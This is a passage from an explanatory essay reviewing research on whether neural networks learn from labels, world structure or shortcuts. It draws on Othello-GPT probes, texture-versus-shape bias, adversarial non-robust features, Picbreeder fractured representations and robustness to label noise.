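Unlike photographs, a board game has an agreed list of hidden causes to look for. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips every line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. It received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3, and had to predict the next square. It never received the rules, the colours of the discs or a picture of the board. A program chose the moves at random from the legal ones, so they reflected no human player's judgement.

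After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have achieved this by memorising games. Li and colleagues removed a quarter of all possible games from the training data by excluding every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. The model still made errors only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included those games.

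They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the model's internal activity to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. A two-layer probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares at the best layer, against about 25% for the same probe on an untrained model. A simpler linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time. The two-layer probe itself might therefore have been working out the board, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) spells out.

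Nanda and colleagues largely answered it in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), which showed that a linear probe could read the board after all if it classified discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested such a probe and measured its accuracy at 0.99. It compared this with the accuracy achievable from a simplified board on which no disc ever flips, which takes much less computation to track. The probe recovered 92% of the gap between that accuracy and a perfect score, so the model must represent most of the effects of flipping.

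A probe can find information that a network never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues changed its internal activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then let the calculation continue. The model's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the altered board with an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the change. The average was 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach, so the model's predictions still followed the rules in positions that never occurred in its training games.

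A defender of the label view can point out that the moves and the rules together determine the position of every disc, so in that sense the model added no information to its data. But each label was only the next move. No label described the board, so the model had to work out the position from its inputs. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks store only copied answers.

### How coherent the learned models are

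A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) imagine a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves more than 99% of the time because a column is almost never full.

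"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposed stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a model that tracks positions should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, the model should distinguish them. The paper applied these tests to networks that had learned to give turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One network trained on the shortest routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, another on approximately shortest routes, and a third on random walks through the streets.

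| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current junction | Score on the same-position test (1 is perfect) | Valid routes when 75% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Approximately shortest | nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 74% |

All three networks scored very well on the older measures. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the street map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over others. Replacing 1% of the shortest-route network's turns with other legal ones reduced the share of its routes that were valid from 99% to 69%.

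The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly even after forced detours. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games failed both tests and broke down at once when forced off its chosen moves. The championship dataset was much smaller, at about 140,000 games, so this isn't a fair comparison of human and random play. But the taxi results also suggest that networks model the process behind their data only as far as the variety in the data requires.

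In a later paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network uses such knowledge when it learns something new. They trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until its predictions were nearly perfect, then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy for a model based on Newton's laws. But the formulas that best described the network's answers made no physical sense, and they differed for each of five samples of solar systems.

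They found something similar in Othello. Pre-training on games did not make a transformer (the type of network used in language models) any more likely to treat identical boards alike when it learned a new task. Other networks they trained to write out the whole board often got discs wrong, but in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. In their words, the networks recovered "enough of" the board to calculate legal moves. This can be true even if a probe can read the board, because a probe detects information whether or not the network relies on it, which is what the new task tests.

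Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with planets to the design of the network. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from building up. When the network was given the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly, as in Kepler's account, and the forces less well. The reverse was true when it was given only two positions.

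The network that saw 100 positions also made the better predictions. So the easiest way to predict an input is sometimes to describe its regularities rather than the mechanism behind them. Kepler's ellipses are still real knowledge about planets, and no single target contained them. But they wouldn't help much with a question about forces, which limits how much generalisation to new tasks we can expect on the representation view.

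### Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

If representations come mainly from the world, networks with different training should end up with similar ones. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow and take on more tasks. They measured how far two networks agreed by comparing which images each network placed closest to a given image. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on more tasks agreed more with one another. Better language models, which received only the images' captions, also agreed more with the vision networks that received the images.

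The agreement between language and vision was low in absolute terms, at most about 0.16 out of 1, and "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether that counts as a lot. Part of the agreement also has a simpler explanation. Most of these networks trained on web material that people had photographed, selected and described, so two networks could agree because they learned from the same human record. That would fit the label view in its wide sense.

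Work on simpler worlds avoids this problem, but its results are mixed. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. By contrast, Liu and colleagues' two networks learned from the same kind of planetary orbits and predicted them well, but represented different quantities, depending only on how many past positions each received as input. Convergence may therefore require similar designs as well as a shared world.

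The training target matters too. Demircan and colleagues compared networks of the same sizes trained on the same images. Some had learned to match pictures to captions, and others to match altered copies of a picture to the original. The two groups' representations differed in how well they separated kinds of object and predicted people's choices.

### What the last layer throws away

The best evidence for the label view comes from the end of the network. In *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), Papyan, Han and Donoho kept training classifiers after they had already got every training image right. In the layer just before the logits, the activity for all training images of one class shrank towards a single point, the class average. The averages themselves moved as far apart as they could. Measured from their common centre, the angle θ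 between any two of C class averages approached

cos θ = −1/(C − 1)

The averages point in opposite directions with two classes, are 120 degrees apart with three, and are almost at right angles with 1,000. In the limit, this layer represents every photograph of a wolf identically, and "wolf" is exactly as far from "husky" as from "teapot". The layer retains only the identity of the class, which is what the label view predicts for the whole network.

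Doimo studied a 152-layer network trained on ImageNet and found that its output grouped related classes together, with animals separate from objects. The loss counts every wrong answer as equally wrong, so the network must have learned these similarities from the photographs.

The collapse has a cost for other tasks. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues tested a range of training losses in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2021), and measured how sharply each made a network separate its classes. Demircan and colleagues, who use the same measure, define it as

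R² = 1 − d_within / d_total

Here d_within is the average distance between the representations of two images of the same class, and d_total is the average distance between any two images, with every class weighted equally. The separation is 0.8 if the two averages are 0.1 and 0.5, and it is 1 under complete collapse.

Kornblith and colleagues found that many alternatives to the standard cross-entropy loss raised accuracy on ImageNet and separated its classes more sharply, but the frozen features from these networks were worse for other tasks. Networks that did better on the labelled task kept less other information in their last layers, much as feature competition would suggest. By contrast, Demircan and colleagues found a weak positive correlation (0.29) between separation and how well networks predicted people's choices. But they measured how well the networks separated the objects in the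 new task, not the classes they were trained on, so the two results are compatible.

The damage was also confined to a small part of the network. Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss made a visible difference only in the last few layers, and that it hardly mattered when they retrained the whole network for the new task.

Researchers can therefore find support for opposite views in the same classifier, depending on which layer they examine. The last layer feeds directly into the logits, so training rewards it only for separating the classes. An early layer feeds thousands of later units that use different information, and edges are useful to nearly all of them. In Doimo's 152-layer network, the photographs formed no separate groups at layer 34. They had split into animals and objects by layer 97, and the final classes appeared only around layer 140. In an image generator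 trained without labels, photographs of the same class were closest together in the middle of the network. Its last layers had to produce pixels, which did not require grouping photographs by class.

Early layers are only weak evidence against the label view, because edges and colours are so general that a defender could accept that networks learn them and keep most of the view. The middle layers are stronger evidence, because Zhou and colleagues found detectors there for lamps and buildings, which no label had named. But a classifier's answer always comes from its last layer, so on an unfamiliar picture the network can represent much of what is there and still give an answer that uses almost none of it.

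## The case that networks learn real patterns, but not the ones people mean

If most of the wolves in a training set stand in snow and most of the huskies stand on grass, a network can classify nearly every picture correctly from the ground alone. No annotator used "wolf" to mean snow, so the network didn't copy this rule from anyone, but it hasn't learned much about wolves either. According to the shortcut view, this is normal. Networks do learn things that their labels don't contain, but they learn whatever best predicts the labels in the training data, which may be something nobody had in mind.

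Supporters of this view can accept most of the evidence for the representation view, since a network that represents an animal's ears can still base its answer on the snow in the background.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in other conditions. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used the idea to connect many failures that researchers had treated separately. They sort the rules a network could learn by how widely they work. Some work only on the training examples, which is ordinary overfitting. Shortcut rules also work on new examples of the same kind, so they pass the usual tests, but they fail when conditions change, while the intended rule still works.

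They demonstrated this by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but did no better than chance when the shapes could appear anywhere. It had learned to tell them apart by position. At least three rules fitted the training data equally well: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Every label was correct, but nothing in the data indicated which rule people wanted.

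The choice between these rules therefore depended on the network. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors everywhere in an image, could not have used the position shortcut.

One of their practical examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scans, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. Perfectly accurate labels would not have prevented this. Another example, an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men, fits the label view better. It was trained on past human decisions, so the preference was already in the labels. But the tool also learned an indirect way to apply it. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from the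 names of women's colleges.

Networks take shortcuts partly because of the loss. Once a network can use the snow to give "wolf" a probability close to 1, the label barely changes the parameters, so learning about ears would reduce the loss very little. Geirhos and colleagues add that gradient descent favours simple functions. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling colours apart, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

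On this account, a network that fails on unfamiliar inputs has often generalised, but in a way nobody intended. Classifiers have missed cows on beaches, and one described green hills with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep. Both errors come from consistently applying a rule that grass indicates grazing animals. Geirhos and colleagues similarly explain fooling images as pictures that contain the patterns a classifier detects but not the object itself.

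This explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people intended, and researchers can attribute almost any mistake to some unintended feature. A proper test requires naming the feature in advance and varying it separately from the intended one.

### Texture and shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classify images by shape or by texture. They started with photographs of objects and close-ups of textures that four well-known networks all classified correctly. They then used a program to redraw the objects with those textures, producing 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 classes, and the networks classified the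 same images.

The shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that matched either cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

The test images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9% for people. For the networks, it ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, and was 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer design. Given an image of a cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant".

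The researchers then made a copy of ImageNet in which each photograph had the style of a randomly chosen painting. The pictures kept their labels and overall shapes, but texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on this copy had a shape bias of 81%. It also handled almost every kind of image distortion better than the ordinary version did, with blurring as the exception, even though it had not trained on any of them.

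This is hard to explain if the labels determine what a network learns, because both training sets had the same labels. A network might come to rely on texture because even small patches of ordinary photographs contain a lot of real information about the class. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to contain an object's outline. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for only 10% of the repainted ones when a version was trained and tested on those instead.

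Later studies have cast doubt on whether the conflict images measure texture alone. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) identifies three problems. The textures included colours and bits of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave networks more texture than shape to work with. People answered by clicking on silhouettes of the classes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also gives examples in which outlines from the texture image show through.

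*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the backgrounds of the test images. The shape bias of ordinary networks then rose about as much as it does after training on repainted pictures. Some of the increase from 22% to 81% may therefore come from learning to ignore backgrounds.

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They smoothed the image to weaken texture, cut it into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, and did the same with a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy with weaker texture and 83% with disrupted global shape, but only 28% with disrupted local shape, where people kept 76%. Burgert and colleagues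 conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape.

The comparison isn't quite even, because by their own measurements this kind of smoothing left about half the texture in an image, whereas the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. The network may therefore depend on texture more than the 80% suggests. The two research groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since both found that older networks depended much more than people do on small details of a picture.

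This is less true of newer networks, so the general claim that neural networks prefer texture is out of date. Burgert and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted, and ConvNeXtV2, a more recent convolutional design, kept 65%. The network that kept 28% was also a ResNet-50, so the improvement must come from the training method. Models trained on images paired with text came closest to people, while several compact networks still depended heavily on local shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that networks also learn to rely on shape when their training imitates the development of human eyesight.

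The features that networks relied on also varied by type of image, with more reliance on colour for medical images and on texture for satellite and aerial images. The shortcut view would predict this, because different features are predictive for each type. Texture is therefore not always a shortcut, since a wheat field seen from above may have no more reliable feature.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

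An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an ordinary image, often invisible to people, that is computed to change a classifier's answer. Many researchers had treated classifiers' vulnerability to these perturbations as a flaw caused by chance patterns in the training sample or by the enormous number of ways an image can vary. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed instead that the perturbations work by changing patterns that really do predict the class.

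Their definitions use two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f turns an image x into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst small change δ that an adversary could make to each image:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a change too small to see can make it misleading. Suppose that wolf fur leaves a pattern in a photograph's pixels that is too faint for anyone to see and is rarer in photographs of huskies. The pattern would be useful for classification, but anyone who knew about it could replace it with the husky pattern without visibly changing the picture. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is robust.

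To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class and changed the pixels slightly until the classifier strongly favoured that class. A dog might still look like a dog to people while the classifier answered "cat".
3. They replaced the original label with the target class, so this dog became a "cat". To people, the new training set looked mislabelled.
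4. They trained a new network on these pictures and labels, then tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

In one version, they chose the target class at random. In another, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "ship". They also repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on normal test images from reduced ImageNet |
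|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class set by a fixed rule and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In the random version, what people could see in a picture was unrelated to its label, so the new network could learn almost only from the perturbations. Yet what it learned worked on unaltered photographs, so those photographs must contain the same patterns, and the patterns must correlate with the correct classes. If the perturbations had only exploited oddities of the first classifier, the new network would have learned those oddities and done no better than guessing.

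The fixed-rule version is a stricter test because the visible content also predicted the new labels. A network that relied on that content would learn to call dogs "cat" and would get nearly every normal test image wrong. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations.

In one of several published replies to the study, Gabriel Goh argued that the perturbations also shift visible features slightly towards the target class, and he measured how much a network could learn from this leak. Ilyas and colleagues describe the amount as small. The leak also can't explain the result with the fixed rule, where the visible features still pointed to the wrong class. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that did not fool other networks and did not teach a new network to classify normal images. Some perturbations are therefore flaws. Ilyas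 and colleagues accept this, and claim only that useful non-robust features exist and are enough to make ordinary classifiers vulnerable.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that even initially sceptical researchers replicated and extended the findings, and asks whether these features are "real" aspects of the world. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images. A pattern created by how someone selected or compressed the photographs would also pass the test, even though it would be an ordinary shortcut.

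*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival explanation based on superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by making them share units. A perturbation could then work because features that share units interfere with each other. But this explanation would also have to account for how well the new networks did on normal images.

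The perturbations came from a classifier that had learned from correct human labels, so a defender of the label view might compare the experiment to distillation. The labels did determine which patterns were useful to that classifier. But the annotators could not have judged the pictures by patterns they couldn't see, so the classifier must have learned those patterns from the pixels.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed that the vulnerability depends on the data. They used a network trained to resist perturbations to rebuild the training pictures, keeping only the features that this network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a classifier with good accuracy on both normal and perturbed images. The usual defence, adversarial training, changes the loss instead. It trains the network on the worst small change to each picture:

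E[max_δ Loss(x + δ, y)]

Adversarial training makes non-robust features unhelpful, but it also discards information that really predicts the class. Discarding it makes sense only if people care about more than accuracy on normal images. Ilyas and colleagues therefore describe adversarial examples as a "human phenomenon", since people decide which changes to an image should not matter.

### The same picture from two networks

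In principle, researchers can expose a shortcut by changing the inputs. But Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that a network can have a poor representation that no such test could find, because the network gives the right output for every input it will ever receive. They argue that such a representation limits what the network can learn later.

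They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea, such as addition, with separate mechanisms in different contexts. It is entangled if things that should vary independently affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones separate.

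To compare the two kinds, they needed networks with the same outputs but different histories. They found them on Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking each pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked, and a program mutated and combined the networks behind them to produce the next set. The networks started small and grew over generations. The site set no target, but one line of descent eventually produced a picture of a skull.

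Kumar and colleagues converted the skull network into a standard layered form that did the same computation. They gave a second network the same architecture but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull's colour at each pixel of a 256-by-256 image. After 100,000 steps, the two networks produced effectively identical images.

Since the inputs are only positions, the activity of any hidden unit can also be drawn as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures became symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stayed that way. Different units corresponded to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth, and the whole network contained only 24 distinct patterns. In the trained network, the skull became symmetrical only at the output layer, after 12 layers of irregular patches that looked nothing like a skull.

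The researchers then varied one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense. They found the same contrast with a butterfly and an apple, and one weight in the bred apple network only swung the stem. They chose the illustrated examples to show both kinds of network at their best, but also released the full set.

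The experiments ruled out two simple explanations for the disorder. One was the use of unusual activation functions, such as the sine waves in Picbreeder networks, but networks trained with standard functions were just as disorganised. The other was that the trained network contained orderly features spread across combinations of units, but examining such combinations, and changing many weights together in random directions, revealed none.

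Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the order in which the networks acquired their features. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, well before anything like a face, so later features built on it. The trained network had to fit both sides of a finished skull at once, and its loss didn't reward using one mechanism for both. Evolution alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because in an earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley, the same evolutionary algorithm produced more bloated networks when it had to match a target picture than when people bred the picture freely.

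### How far the skull generalises

These networks are tiny, and each one produces only a single picture. They trained on every pixel, so the comparison doesn't test whether a fractured network generalises worse to new inputs. It does show that networks with very different representations can produce the same outputs, and that these representations respond differently when the networks' weights change.

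The comparison also favours the bred network. That network generated the original skull, so the skull was bound to have a tidy description in terms of the network's features. A photograph or a body of text may have no such description. People also guided each step of the breeding, and people tend to like symmetry. The tidy representation therefore partly reflects human judgement, which users expressed by choosing between pictures rather than labelling them.

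Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models by analogy. The skull stands for everything a model can do, each position in it stands for a prompt, and the colour at that position stands for the answer. In their examples, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. The image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025 could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's.

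GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with the animals. Kumar and colleagues say that more training may have unified its mechanisms for adding, or may only have given it separate mechanisms for more cases. If mistakes count as evidence for the hypothesis but correct answers don't count against it, a model's outputs can't settle the question. Evidence from inside models is more useful. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of Othello-GPT that found it tracked the board with many narrow rules. One applied only when a player had just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 were already occupied. A model can therefore represent nearly the whole board, as the probes showed, without anything like a general rule for flipping discs.

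Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, argues theoretically that minimising training error systematically produces fractured representations, but does not test this. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is more favourable to language models' usual architecture. It argues that if the data come from several independent sources, a network can track each source along its own directions of activity instead of tracking every combination. With five sources that each need a three-dimensional description, this takes 10 dimensions, whereas tracking every combination takes 243.

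The two claims can both be true, because a network could keep its sources separate in its activity and still use several duplicate mechanisms to calculate each one. This is why Kumar and colleagues relied so much on changing the weights.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct independent test in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They kept the sparse pattern of connections from a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the retrained network's units became symmetrical, but it never recovered the organisation of the original. In another experiment, they trained a fully connected network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others, retraining it each time. This reduced it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical features. Three standard ways of removing weights did not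 produce such features at the same final size. The result also depended on the number of layers, and the best number was different for each picture.

The score Do and colleagues used for organisation is crude. They changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. A weight that hardly affects the picture would pass this test as easily as one that opens the skull's mouth. Even so, the symmetrical features suggest that gradient descent can find partly unified solutions if the architecture makes them easy enough to reach.

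Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the loss instead of the architecture. They trained a second, small network to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activity, and penalised the first network wherever the reconstruction failed. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the penalty favours them:

total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error

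The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With the penalty, gradient descent drew the Picbreeder butterfly using visibly more regular units. Sheppard and colleagues also tested the penalty on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. An ordinary small transformer fitted its training examples in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve new ones. The typical network trained with the penalty needed about a twelfth as many steps as one trained without it.

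The ordinary network, trained by gradient descent with only a standard penalty on large weights, also developed highly regular units by the time it could solve new problems. Ordinary training therefore does not inevitably produce fractured representations, at least on a small and perfectly regular task.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the benefits of a unified representation. They built a network by hand to compute y = |x|, with a single weight controlling the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained it on positive values of x only, repeatedly changing the target slope slightly and then changing it back. The network kept its accuracy on negative values much better than networks that had learned the function by gradient descent, although too large a change in the slope broke the symmetry. Picbreeder networks had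 a similar advantage with pictures.

Lehman and Stanley also point out that one dataset can support several unified representations. Between −1 and 1, the function |x| is identical to one section of a repeating zigzag. A network that had learned the zigzag would be just as well organised but would give very different answers outside that range. So a well-organised representation doesn't guarantee that a network has learned what people meant, which is the same problem as in the stars and moons example.

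Lehman and Stanley worked on both the original hypothesis and the new penalty, so much of the follow-up evidence comes from the same small group of researchers. Nobody has yet shown how much fracture there is in a large language model, or how much it affects performance. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a recreation of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures. This could help show whether human choosers are essential, but the recreation was not designed to reproduce the quality of the original representations.

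### Causes and remedies

The three views differ on why a classifier calls a husky in the snow a wolf. On the label view, the network has no human judgement to apply because nobody labelled huskies in snow, so people need to label some. On the representation view, the training data were too narrow for the network to learn what distinguishes the animals, so it needs broader data or a more demanding task. On the shortcut view, the network learned that snow indicates a wolf, which was a rule that worked on its training data. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because the rule would work on them too.

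In practice, the remedies overlap. Adding a few thousand labelled photographs of huskies in snow would be a suitable remedy on all three views. Researchers can distinguish the views by changing the pictures and keeping the labels, as Geirhos and colleagues did with the paintings. The large rise in shape bias is hard to explain on the label view, even if backgrounds explain part of it. The improvement Burgert and colleagues found with modern training is also good evidence for the representation view, since nobody had to identify and remove a particular shortcut. Better labels or more pixels could not have helped with the skull, because the trained network's output was already right. Only a different architecture, loss or order of learning could have changed its representation.

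The shortcut view also implies that people have to decide which patterns the network should use, even if they don't have to supply everything the network learns. This is harder when the network detects patterns that people can't see. A pneumonia classifier might rely on a faint sign in the lungs that no radiologist has noticed, or on a token that one hospital puts on its scans. Both would lower the training loss, and telling them apart would require scans from other hospitals.

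## Whether networks copy their labellers' mistakes or correct them

If a network held only its labellers' judgements, it should be no more accurate than they were. In experiments, networks have learned to read digits from data in which almost nine in ten labels were wrong, but they have also picked up the habits of individual annotators. Whether a network corrects mistakes or copies them depends mostly on whether the mistakes are independent or shared. Independent mistakes largely cancel out in training, but a network learns shared ones like any other pattern.

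### Mistakes that cancel out

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues took a standard set of handwritten digits and, for every correctly labelled example, added 100 with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. A four-layer convolutional network trained on this mixture still got 91% of the test digits right.

Counting the labels makes this less surprising. Suppose a picture of a 3 has 100 random labels and one correct one. The random labels include about ten of each digit, so the correct label brings the total for "3" to about 11 out of 101, compared with about 10 for every other digit. Since the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the spread of labels, the ideal network would give "3" a probability of about 0.109 and every other digit about 0.099. Its top answer would be right, though with low confidence.

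These counts are only averages. For a single picture, the number of random votes for any one digit typically varies by about three, which is more than the right digit's average lead of one, so the most common of the picture's 101 labels would be right only about 15% of the time. The lead becomes reliable when the network combines the labels of many similar pictures. Over 100 pictures of a 3, the right digit leads each wrong one by 100 votes on average, and that lead typically varies by only about 45.

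So averaging works only if the network treats different pictures of a 3 as alike, and the labels don't determine how well it does that. With the same labels, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached only 40%. The label view is consistent with random mistakes cancelling out, but it doesn't easily explain why one network cancels them so much better than another.

Other results from Rolnick and colleagues also suggest that a label mostly affects inputs similar to its own. In an experiment with the small photographs of CIFAR-10, random labels on pictures from a different collection reduced accuracy about half as much as random labels on CIFAR-10's own pictures. Random labels on white noise did not reduce it.

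The network still needs more data to find the right answer among random mistakes. To read 90% of the digits correctly, it needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

The averaging argument fails when one wrong label is as common as the right one, because the loss then no longer favours the right answer. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by skewing the noisy labels towards particular digits, with 20 noisy labels for each correct one. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with evenly spread mistakes until the most common wrong digit was about as frequent as the right one.

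ImageNet contains a real example of a mistake that is common but still in the minority. Its class "tiger cat" should contain domestic cats with striped coats, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that it also contains wild cats and many tigers. A model that matches pictures to text identified 23.8% of the class's training pictures as tigers, an estimate that Kisel and colleagues trust. Each class has about 1,300 training pictures, so roughly 300 tigers are labelled "tiger cat" and nearly 1,300 are labelled "tiger". A network that groups tigers together should therefore still label them "tiger".

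A network trained on ImageNet's labels could not recover the intended meaning of "sunglass". The definition describes a convex lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the class is full of pictures of sunglasses, which also have their own class. Averaging over the pictures can't correct this error, because hardly any of them show the lens.

### Mistakes that labellers share

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of mistake while keeping the number of mistakes the same. The labeller and the student were both simple classifiers that used a language model's frozen representation of science questions. The labeller received only some of the representation's features and the student received all of them, so the student could in principle reproduce every one of the labeller's answers.

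A student trained on the labeller's answers was not much more accurate than the labeller. The researchers then randomly flipped enough of the correct labels to match the labeller's accuracy, and a student trained on these became substantially more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random mistakes to one labeller's answers. A student trained on these was about as accurate as the original labeller, so it had learned the labeller's own mistakes but not the random ones.

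People's labels usually contain both kinds of mistake, and the way researchers collect labels affects the mix. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) traced many of ImageNet's problems to how its makers collected labels. The makers searched for each class name on several search engines and used that name as the proposed label for every picture returned. Annotators then saw a grid of these pictures and selected the ones that contained the object, with instructions to ignore anything else in view. They never chose between labels and did not know what the other classes were.

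An annotator who is shown a terrier labelled as a similar breed will probably confirm the label. When Tsipras and colleagues asked annotators about other labels as well, the annotators accepted one of these at least as often as the recorded label for nearly 40% of pictures. Yet models could distinguish some pairs of classes that annotators confused, probably because the search engines had already separated those classes well. In those cases, the networks did better than the people who had checked the labels, but the extra information may have come from people who described the pictures on the web.

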